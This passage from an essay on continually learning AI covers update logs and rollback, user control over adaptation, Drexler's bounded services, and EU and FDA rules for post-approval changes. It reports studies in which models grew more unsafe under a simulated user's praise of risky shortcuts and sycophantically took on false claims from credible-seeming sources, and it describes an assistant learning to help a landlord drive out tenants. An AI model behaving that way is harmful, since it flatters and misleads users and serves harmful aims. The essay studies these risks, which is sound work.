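A record of updates should include what the system learned, the source of that information and which version was running. Without its logs, Shao's group would have known that the service agent got worse but not that a refund had triggered the decline. The developer also needs to be able to undo an update, although this does not recover refunds the agent has already paid. Deleting a bad note is simple unless the system has already based other notes on it. Restoring an earlier set of weights is reliable, but it also removes everything useful the system has learned since.

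### Does adaptation spread power?

All of these controls require someone to have authority over what a system learns. McDonald hopes for nearly the opposite. He argues that training and bias are the same kind of information, so a system that can adapt to its work can also adapt to the people using it. An agent becomes useful by learning a person's needs, which reflect that person's values. McDonald concludes that making AI more powerful will mean giving up central control over it, and that the next generation of tools will be more democratic because they are more flexible.

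An assistant that has learned how a director likes her letters written is probably more useful to her than a single model trained for everyone. But a system can learn someone's values without serving them. A salesman who learns that a customer worries about her children can use this to sell her insurance she doesn't need.

A system that adopts its user's values will also adopt bad ones. If a landlord wants to drive out his tenants, an assistant he trains would learn his values rather than theirs and get steadily better at helping him.

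Well-meaning users can also make a system less safe by giving it bad feedback. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory containing both sound and misleading advice, then asked three rounds of related questions. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested with a safety instruction and a tool for correcting its memory. Its share of unsafe answers fell from 53% to 43% over the three rounds without the user's feedback, but rose from 52% to 61% with it. The two safeguards together made the model much safer, mostly because of the instruction, but they did not stop the user's feedback from making unsafe answers more common.

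*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models adopt false claims attributed to other people as well as those made by users, and that more credible sources have more influence. An assistant could therefore abandon its user's correct view because an official-looking website contradicts it.

McDonald's conclusion about power also depends on who controls the updates. A company that stores the weights and memories can decide which lessons to keep, reset the system, or train it to favour the company's own products, even while giving every customer a highly personal assistant. Cursor's autocomplete model, for example, learns from its users, but the company decides what to train on. Adaptation spreads power only if users can inspect what their system has learned, change it, and take it to another provider.

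Giving users complete control would spread power further, but it would also let the landlord remove any limits on his assistant. As a compromise, users could control their own notes and preferences while someone else enforces a short list of limits that no user can change. That is less democratic than McDonald would like, and people would still have to agree on who writes the list.

### Broad models and bounded services

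Keeping a model fixed avoids many of these problems, because the developer can study one version for months and the results stay relevant. But a broad model can do more things than anyone can list, so evaluators may never test the ability that turns out to matter. A fixed model's mistakes also last until the next release. If it misunderstands a tax rule, a million users may make the same error on their returns. An adaptive system could learn the correct rule from the first few complaints, but it could also learn a wrong one from a few confident users.

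K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed another arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developers would build many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited resources and time. One might translate a contract, another might check the translation, and others would help develop new services. Together they could cover as wide a range of work as a single general agent.

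Drexler also separates learning from use. Developers would collect experience from many copies of a service, train on it centrally and then release an improved version, as a carmaker might with self-driving software. This leaves time to test each version before anyone relies on it. Developers would also keep control of learning, so the approach would do little to fulfil McDonald's hopes.

One objection is that general agents may be more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outperform those that only advise, partly because they can choose what to learn from. A firm may also prefer one assistant that stores the context of a whole job to a dozen services that each have only part of it.

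Bounded services can also fail in combination, in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European regulatory think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system retrains it, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A "high-risk" rating now describes a different group of people, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

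If developers build the services from one general model, a translation service may still have the model's other abilities, including untested ones, with only the harness restricting it to translation. Drexler's proposal is most convincing when the services are narrow in what they can do as well as in what their developers ask of them.

### Two rules for systems that change after approval

The European Union and the United States both have rules that let a developer get some changes approved in advance. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which CERRE explains is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

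The European Commission's *Article 43* page makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, whose changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time.

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants and retrains itself every month on recent applications. If the original assessment covered this retraining and limited how far accuracy could differ between groups of applicants, the company could continue without a new assessment as long as the system stayed within those limits. This exception would not apply if the system began using video interviews, which nobody had planned for.

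These rules are not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments to Article 43 reproduced in *AI Act Documents* concern how companies assess products and do not change the exception for learning. An amendment to Article 72 requires the Commission to issue guidance by September 2, 2027 on how providers should plan to monitor systems already on the market.

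The US rule covers only medical devices, but it already applies. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

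- **A description of the modifications**, such as retraining a scan-reading system on images from a new scanner.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass and how the manufacturer will release it.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

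If the retrained scan reader misses more tumours than the protocol allows, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Plans can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA's guidance is more specific about how to test a change than the EU's exception is. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells says it is unclear how the EU's assessment rules apply to medical devices that keep learning.

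Both rules suit a system that gets better at a known job. They suit the kind of adaptation McDonald wants much less well, because a developer can't describe in advance what a system will learn from situations nobody has foreseen. A provider could write a broad plan, but the broader it is, the less the original tests show about the changes it permits.

The EU exception fits general-purpose assistants even less well. CERRE points out that they usually have no initial conformity assessment for a specific purpose, so there is no approved baseline to judge a change against. If the firm's office assistant starts by summarising CVs and gradually learns to rank applicants, it may move into a high-risk use without anyone releasing an update.
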